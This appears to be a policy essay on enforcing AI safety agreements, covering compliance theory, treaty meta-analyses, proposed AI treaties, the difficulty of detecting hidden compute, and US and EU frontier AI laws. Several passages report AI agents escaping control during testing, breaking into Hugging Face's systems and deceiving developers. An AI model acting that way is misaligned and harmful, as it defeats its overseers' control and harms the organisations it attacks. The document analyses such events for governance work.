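For AI companies, *L* has mostly been small. Ten months after the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, the signatories that missed it had suffered no obvious consequences. *G* can be very large, and it grows when rivals keep their word, because a developer that keeps training while four others pause could take much of the market. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) recounts that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower AI development in September 2026. That same month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

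Governments can impose heavy losses on a company when they want to. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both down for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June. Rasser calls emergency export controls a blunt tool and complains that the US lacks both a trusted process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies. Losing a leading product for 18 days harms a company, but the threat of such a loss deters particular conduct only if companies know beforehand which conduct will trigger it.

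A company also can't lose more than it has. If a firm worth $20 billion could gain $10 billion from a breach, even the threat of losing everything will deter it only if the chance of detection is above one half. A catastrophe could cause damage many times what the firm is worth, so no fine could cover it.

No court or police force stands above states, so a state's *L* consists of whatever other states choose to do. They can restrict trade, expel it from a shared programme, or drop their own restraint, which is the easiest option to carry out. Suppose secret training gives a state an advantage worth 10 a year. Once its rival notices and resumes training, the state is worse off by 5 a year than when both held back. If the rival notices after one year, the losses take two years to cancel the gain, and if it notices after four years, they take eight. If a four-year lead would bring lasting superiority,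 the losses might never arrive. The threat of retaliation therefore works best where others would notice quickly and a short lead is not decisive. Many governments suspect that a short lead in AI would be decisive.

### The dispute over compliance

Many scholars doubt that threats explain much of what states do. In "On Compliance" (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. States negotiated the terms to suit their interests, their officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to keep reconsidering it, and they accept the norm that treaties bind. States that fall short usually do so because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to comply, or changing an economy takes time. Sanctions solve none of these problems and are expensive to impose. Chayes and Chayes preferred clearer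 rules, technical help, openness about what each state is doing, and good ways to settle disputes.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply but thought this proved little, because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They defined a treaty's *depth* as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. A shallow treaty might have a *G* of 1, so a 20% chance of losing 10 is enough to deter violations. If a deeper treaty raises *G* to 100, the loss must exceed 500 at the same chance of detection. On this view, a good record under shallow treaties without penalties is almost no evidence of whether a deep treaty could also do without them.

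Both accounts explain some of what has happened with AI. The quarrel over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the kind of case Chayes and Chayes had in mind, since the two sides mainly disagreed about what the Seoul commitments required. Lack of capacity is also a problem, because nobody can yet measure quickly and cheaply how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. But neither explains why some companies published no framework. The promise to publish one was clear, and a company that can train a large model can afford to write a policy document.

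Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally seems to better support the argument of Downs and his co-authors, since it lasted only while it was easy to keep. The Paris Call's clause on outside testing was designed to require little, so even perfect compliance would not be an achievement.

OpenAI's behaviour over Astra is the best evidence against the need for enforcement. It accepted extra costs and delays, although no outsider could have punished it under the framework for doing less. Still, another break-in like the one at Hugging Face could have driven away customers and brought in regulators, so OpenAI faced possible losses even if no agreement specified them.

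The record in global health is also mixed. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, an article on the new pandemic agreement, cites research that several mechanisms have secured compliance even with non-binding rules. But it also reports that critics routinely question whether the self-assessments states file under the existing health rules are reliable, and that few states use voluntary outside reviews. In past emergencies, some governments refused to share data, drugs or vaccines when sharing demanded the most of them and was most useful.

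### What 224 studies found about treaties

Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to settle part of this dispute with data in a 2022 *PNAS* paper. They gathered 224 studies of the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, they converted each result to a common statistical scale.

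Treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and only those on trade and finance have done so consistently. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports no measurable effects for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. Studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child associated it with worse human rights practices and more child labour. One possible reason is that repressive governments sign for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was linked to one of the largest reductions in child labour.

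Outside trade and finance, the researchers compared four design choices:

| Design choice | Link to better results |
|---|---|
| Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion | Yes |
| Complaint procedures | None found |
| Oversight | None found |
| Transparency | None found |

This counts against the AI agreements, which consist largely of transparency and some oversight. It also fits the inequality, because transparency raises *p*, but *p* × *L* is still close to zero if *L* is.

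The timing of treaties' effects complicates the case for penalties. Effects were larger when researchers measured from signing than from ratification or the date the treaty took legal force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that effective treaties work mainly through socialisation, as governments take on shared expectations while negotiating, and less through later legal processes. This supports Chayes and Chayes. Penalties and socialisation may be compatible, since a government that has to accept sanctions for a breach will probably think harder about what it is signing, but the studies don't show whether this happens.

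Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can agree. By that standard, the nine countries behind the Paris Call had a better chance than the 88 countries and organisations in New Delhi. But a small group without the US and China leaves out most frontier AI development.

The evidence on enforcement is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody assigned sanctions to treaties at random. States may agree to sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case the sanctions would not explain their compliance. The meaning of enforcement also varies. The published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, includes "naming and shaming" among its examples, along with fines and legal penalties, whereas Poirier and Hoffman give sanctions and expulsion. Effects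 on trade are also easier to measure than wars that a security treaty prevented. And 224 studies is a small number given that there are more than 250,000 treaties. Poirier and Hoffman call for better research, although they conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

Understanding why trade treaties work helps in applying this to AI. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* compares several kinds of agreement by who has an interest in others' compliance. The last column of the table below extends the comparison to AI.

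| Subject | Who cares about a breach | What holds the agreement together | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | The trading partner, which can withdraw its own concessions | Exchange of benefits, with a system for settling disputes | Access to chips and markets |
| Human rights | Mostly people inside the country; other states lose little | Reporting, monitoring and individual complaints | Unfair automated decisions by a government |
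| Disarmament | Every other state | Independent inspection | A model that could escape control or help someone make a weapon |

The dangers that most worry Bengio and other critics belong in the disarmament row. One state's reckless training run could harm all the others, so they have a strong reason to care whether it complies. This is an advantage over human rights treaties, but states also need a way to respond to a breach. Trade agreements have one built in, and an AI agreement could too if it gave members something valuable that the others could withdraw. The Paris Call gives its signatories very little, so expelling one would do it little harm.

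### A binding treaty without a penalty

An agreement can be legally binding without carrying a penalty, as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls the Council's convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

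The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the EU, the UK and the US. A signatory becomes a party only when it ratifies, and the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Parties must make sure that AI systems remain consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle.

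The convention's duties are strict for public authorities and for companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party chooses whether to apply its principles and obligations directly or to address the risks by "other appropriate measures". Most frontier developers are private companies, so the convention lets each country choose how to handle the companies that matter most. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. It also largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Several of the worst recent incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, happened during tests of unreleased models, so it is debatable whether the convention would cover them.

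Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must set up some form of oversight at home. States that disagree about what the convention means are to negotiate or find another peaceful solution. No international body can fine a party, suspend its privileges or order it to stop a project. On the three measures from *The Concept of Legalization*, the convention is high on obligation, low on precision and very low on delegation. Depending on the country, citizens may be able to use it in a national court, which they cannot do with the Bletchley Declaration. But the convention relies on mechanisms that Hoffman and colleagues did not find to be linked to better results.

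The New Delhi pledges of February 2026 create no legal duty, so CeSIA's complaint of "zero constraint" is accurate. But penalties would not have improved the companies' pledges much, because the companies have little to gain by refusing to share usage data or test in more languages, and a breach would not endanger many people. Critics who care about severe risks therefore have more reason to object to what the pledges cover than to the lack of penalties.

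### The conditional treaty and its rivals

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals for AI treaties and then wrote their own. Most of the proposals use compute thresholds, and those for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and a few add a third, above which no one could.

Their own *conditional treaty* has a single threshold and no exemption for an international laboratory. It would work roughly like this:

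1. National AI safety institutes set the threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. They, or other public bodies, test any model above it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
3. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state makes sure that development pauses.
4. Cloud companies report how much computing their customers use. Governments track chips, and inspectors visit data centres.

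The treaty is conditional because the pause depends on the institutes' judgement of a particular model. It would ideally cover military as well as civilian projects, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that it can't be effective without the US and China.

If a company broke the treaty's rules, its own government would stop the project. No one has that role when a state breaks them, because the treaty leaves enforcement to the states themselves and lists no penalty for a state that refuses. If a national institute judged a military model too dangerous and the government went ahead anyway, other members would have grounds to complain but no agreed response. Their inspectors might discover the breach, which would raise *p* but not *L*.

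As a possible remedy, Scholefield and colleagues favour offering states trade and a share of AI's benefits as reasons to join, citing Hoffman's results. They describe a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify whether states meet common standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so every member would help punish outsiders and no single government would have to lead. If the US and China both joined, few other countries could bear the loss of trade from staying out. But the threat would be much weaker against the US or China, since either could refuse to join and still have a huge domestic market.

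Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes enforcing rules through access to chips. An international agency would monitor national rules, and a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would build on existing export controls. The states that control the chip supply could then punish others by cutting them off. This is a serious threat to a country that cannot make its own advanced chips, but it is weaker if the country expects to go without them whether or not it complies, because it then has less reason to comply.

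Supporters of a near-total halt have suggested the harshest penalties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty of this kind, Aaron Scher considers responding to violations with sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. Destroying a data centre would certainly make *L* large, but governments would be very reluctant to bomb one in a country with nuclear weapons, and a rival that knows this will discount the threat heavily.

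### The enforcement breaking point

Under all these treaties, someone must detect a breach before anyone can respond, and detection gets harder as dangerous models need less computing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how far a limit on computing can fall before a method of enforcing it stops working, a level they call the *enforcement breaking point*.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments have to stop monitored data centres from breaking the rules, bring every new chip into monitored data centres, and find the chips that nobody has declared. They expect the first two to work fairly well. As a last resort, inspectors can have the power cut at a monitored site. Governments could also halt chip production, because so few companies can do the hardest steps. For example, only ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chips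 require.

Enforcement fails first at finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

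These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public sources connect 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Much of the rest could probably be traced with more work, but perhaps a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Spies and whistleblowers may know more than the public, and the 10,000 figure is based on a single study of satellite images.

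The size of a hidden site matters because it affects how quickly the site could reach proposed training limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that prohibit training above a fixed limit: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret site would reach those limits in roughly the following times.

| Hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
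|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The strictest limits are the hardest to enforce. A site too small for satellites to pick out reliably could exceed the lowest of the three limits in a month, whereas exceeding the highest within a year would take a secret site of about 80,000 chips. A single server with eight such chips could reach 10²¹ FLOP, the lowest figure in Scholefield and colleagues' review, in less than four days. Even a high limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, eventually to a level where detection fails.

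As *p* falls, *L* has to rise. With a *G* of 10, a drop in *p* from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the necessary loss from 20 to 200. Koopmanschap and Barten do not propose a way to impose such a loss. They acknowledge that their analysis ends at detection and does not specify what response would deter a violation. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles and disputes over sovereignty, any of which might stop enforcement long before technical limits do.

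### Whether a great power would accept it

The table compares the proposals by who would impose penalties. The last column is a judgement about the US and China, and events could change it.

| Proposal | Who punishes | With what | Likely reaction of a great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty | Each state punishes its own developers | A pause | Easiest to accept, since it polices itself |
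| Certification of states | All certified states | Loss of trade in AI products | Attractive as a founder, resented as a target |
| Belfield's chip agreement | States that control the chip supply | No advanced chips | Acceptable to a supplier; others would build their own |
| Penalties in Scher's talk | Other states in the treaty | Sanctions, destruction of infrastructure | Destruction almost certainly unacceptable |

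*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The paper suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, an idea that many scholars and officials favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, but states would have to hand over a technology they regard as vital to their security.

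Economic penalties work badly against a country that can retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that several large American chipmakers, among them Intel and Qualcomm, earned more in China than in the US, so restrictions on sales to China also hurt American firms. China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and has used export controls of its own. When American tariffs made Chinese goods more expensive, supply chains shifted to avoid the tariffs.

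Goldstein and Salib think pressure could still be useful before an agreement exists. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US should use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal, in which the US would also have to give something up. Afterwards, each side would still need a reason to stay in the agreement.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that such a reason already exists, because mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states. Whether they are right depends on how a government values the possible outcomes. The numbers here are invented, and higher numbers are better for the state that is choosing.

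| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 0 |
| Race, if it thinks a lead is worth the danger | 10 | 3 |
| Race, if it thinks racing is too dangerous even for the winner | 6 | 3 |

A government that thinks a lead is worth the danger does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Even if its rival holds back, it will do the same only if the expected penalty for racing is above 2. A government that fears the race itself needs no penalty, but with these numbers it should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will too.

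In the second case, checking largely replaces punishment. This fits the argument by Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. None of these is a penalty, but if both governments see the danger as Martin and Kelly do, the prospect that the other side will resume development may be penalty enough. Wagman (2026) reaches a similar position in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* without relying on goodwill. He proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes because restraint is rational only for a side that is confident the other is constrained too.

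An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now, and recommends that each country reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. There is a precedent from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy.

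Neither government needed a penalty there, because *G* was zero or less. The statement was also shallow by the standard of Downs and his co-authors, because neither side had to change course. Such parallel restraint is worth having, but it covers only the risks that each government already wants to avoid. It would probably not stop a training run that one government considered dangerous but thought would win the race.

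Governments may value the outcomes differently after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The incidents of summer 2026 were a mild test of this, and led 22 leaders to issue the Call for Control, but the leaders proposed no penalties. If a worse incident changes minds, governments will have little time to work out who may order a pause, how long a state has to answer an accusation, and which benefits it loses if the answer is unsatisfactory. They could draft those rules now, even if the US and China are not yet willing to sign them.

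## How voluntary commitments become law

Defenders of voluntary promises are largely right that the promises came first and that laws with many of the same ideas followed, though critics often treat the promises as a substitute for law. In early 2023 no company had a safety framework. The EU and California now expect the largest AI developers to have one, and New York will from January 2027. But some of the promises' weaknesses also carried over into the laws.

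### From company policies to legislation

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first one to September of that year. The Seoul commitments came eight months later, so they spread an existing practice.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The Seoul summit had little influence on the Act itself, because negotiators had settled its main terms by December 2023 and EU governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. The duty to assess and reduce severe risks was already becoming law, and the companies' frameworks offered a practical way to fulfil it.

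California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, explicitly builds on companies' voluntary practices. It became law in September 2025, and its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislators also found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail, and that reporting therefore had to be mandatory.

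SB 53 does not mention the Seoul commitments. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that its transparency rules drew on the work of a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom. The Seoul summit probably influenced the bill indirectly, by prompting companies to publish safety frameworks, which made it easier to call the practice normal.

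| Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define measurable risk tiers | Describe how the company defines its thresholds |
| Stop if the risk cannot be reduced | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | No equivalent |
| Report publicly | Report to the EU AI Office | Publish the framework and a report on each new model |
| Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Describe how the company uses outsiders, and to what extent they took part |

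California's law does not include the promise to stop. It requires a company to review its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but does not require a particular decision.

SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, was stricter than SB 53. It would have required developers to test their models for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. It passed both chambers in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 was easier to pass partly because it required the leading companies to do things they mostly did already. Voluntary practice can make a law easier to pass and also limit how much the law requires.

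### What companies must write, and who can punish them

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main documents | A framework and a risk report on each model | A framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use | A framework and a report on each new model |
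| Who gets them | The EU AI Office | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the internal-use summaries | The public and state authorities |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state's Attorney General | The state's Attorney General |
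| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can sign the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and must then give the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

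In California, the main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement addresses the SaferAI study's criticism of unexplained changes.

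SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and with reasonable grounds. It protects some employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the law would not clearly protect the kind of conversation at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

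The $1 million fine under California's SB 53 is tiny for a large developer. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. Suppose keeping a promise would delay a product by a week and cost $70 million. Even if detection and punishment were certain, the company would save $69 million by breaking the promise and paying one fine. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is $1.5 billion, so a 10% chance of the full fine gives an expected loss of $150 million, more than twice the cost of the delay. The Californian total could be higher if a court counted many violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether ignoring a promise for a month is one violation or thirty.

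Legislators had considered stronger versions. One draft would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Later changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and counting some types of safety incident only if they cause actual harm, according to a subsequent Assembly analysis.

New York went through a similar process. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the maximum fines had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed on 27 March 2026, cut these to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final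 act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

The RAISE Act goes further than SB 53 by giving a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Large developers will help pay for oversight. Like California's law, the act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. If the office can define what an adequate framework contains, New York could make vague frameworks harder to defend without passing another law.

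### A regulator tests "may consider"

Most of the companies in the SaferAI study used discretionary wording for important decisions. A framework might say, for example, that the company may consider pausing development if a model reaches a critical threshold before adequate safeguards exist. Under that clause, the company could keep training a model that had reached the threshold, even without those safeguards.

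California's Attorney General can sue a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". To win, the state would have to establish three things:

1. **The condition was met.** The company's own test report from March puts the model over the threshold, so this is easy to prove. With a vaguer threshold, the case might already fail here.
2. **The clause then required something.** It did not. "May" gives permission, and a company that never considers a pause has not gone against it.
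3. **The company failed to do it.** Since the clause required nothing, there was nothing to fail to do.

The state loses although it has proved every fact. Other wordings would give it a better chance.

| Clause | What the state would have to prove | Likely result if the company kept training |
|---|---|---|
| "may consider a pause" | No fact would be enough | No breach |
| "will consider a pause" | That nobody considered it | No breach if the minutes show a short discussion |
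| "will pause if the risk is unacceptable" | That the company found the risk unacceptable | No breach unless its records contain that judgement |
| "will pause within 24 hours if outside testers get past the safeguards in 1% of attempts or more" | The test result, and that training continued | Breach |

The Attorney General could invoke other parts of SB 53. If the chief executive had told the public that the company always pauses at this threshold, that statement might be misleading. The state could also argue that the framework fails to describe how the company applies safeguards. But SB 53 lists subjects a framework must cover and sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could probably comply by describing a very permissive approach. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

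The same "may consider a pause" clause would fall short of the EU code. A company that signs the code commits to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office could object to the company's framework before anything went wrong. The company still makes the first judgement of what is acceptable, but the Office can examine its reasons.

California's approach can also reward a company for promising less. Suppose one developer makes ten firm promises and has a 5% chance of being fined the maximum $1 million for each, while its rival only says ten times that it "may consider" doing something. The first developer's expected fine is $500,000, and the rival's is zero. That difference hardly matters to either company, but a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and access to internal emails, so a cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to make its promises as vague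 as its rival's.

It is hard to tell whether this has happened. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons. Customers and staff may also value firm promises, which gives companies an incentive to keep them.

Supporters of SB 53 see its main purpose as producing evidence for better rules later, so they think it is wrong to judge the law mainly by what it forbids. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the dilemma that legislators may entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people unprotected by waiting. Under SB 53, companies design their own practices and disclose them, and the state checks what they report. Singer and colleagues accept that the law should not be the last word, and they treat the required level of detail in frameworks as a choice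 California still has to make. They know the subject well, but not all of them are detached from it. One has since joined the state office that receives companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

This defence is persuasive as long as legislators use the evidence. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring state agencies, from January 2027, to publish yearly summaries of incidents and recommend updates to the law's main definitions. But it doesn't require recommendations on whether companies' thresholds are safe enough.

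### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Act gave the AI Office powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. By December the Office had held these powers for four months, which is little time to investigate a developer, hear its defence and impose a fine. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

SB 53 was first tested within weeks of taking effect, when the watchdog group complained about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied violating the law. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines and that the case might set a precedent. The dispute was over an ambiguous passage in OpenAI's framework, so it was close to a real example of the "may consider" problem.

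California's law also didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models entered the company's systems without injuring anyone. The law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer can qualify without any injury, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Wiener called the law's failure to cover the break-in a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

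California sued OpenAI anyway. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so SB 53 may still be relevant. The complaint describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure.

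OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has not yet ruled. If the state wins, a voluntary promise could have legal force without any AI law, because a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't use may be misleading its customers. This too could encourage companies to promise less, although they would then have less to advertise.

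The case also shows how much an investigator with legal powers can learn. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Even so, the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

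California is considering stricter rules. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards. Moses points out that, until legislators act, no Californian law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

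### Federal attempts to override state laws

A federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state laws on the same subject. AI companies have an understandable reason to want this, since California, New York and Illinois have now passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Critics worry that Congress might remove the state rules and put little in their place.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A comprehensive AI bill was before Congress in November 2026, but Barmann reports that it had not passed despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

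President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions his executive order of late 2025, and Moses reports that an AI Litigation Taskforce in the Justice Department is targeting California's laws, among others. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. New York may have prepared for this. MultiState notes that the final RAISE Act covers only models developed or operated in the state, which could help it survive a legal challenge.

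SB 53 lets California allow companies to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own if the federal one is at least as strict. Breaking the federal standard then counts as breaking SB 53. Congress could use the same approach more broadly by setting a national minimum and letting states exceed it. Companies would still face different state rules, but a weak federal law would do less damage.

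### A lawsuit to stop development

Some campaigners have gone to court without waiting for legislators. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco. They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

The plaintiffs base their case on California's Unfair Competition Law and rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs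 argue that the companies know of the danger and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

A private lawsuit under this law seems unlikely to produce a general halt, because plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property, and a judge may think that a decision of this size belongs to legislators. But even an unsuccessful case could make internal documents public. Companies could also learn from it that a frank warning may later become evidence against them. SB 53 addresses this problem by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, so a company can report a failure to the state without immediately disclosing it to everyone who might sue.

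### Antitrust law and mutual promises

Companies could in principle enforce a safety agreement among themselves, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay a model on its own, but if four rivals agree to delay theirs, the agreement can look like a cartel that limits supply. If one breaks the agreement and the others refuse to sell it computing power, the refusal can look like an illegal boycott.

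Good motives are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

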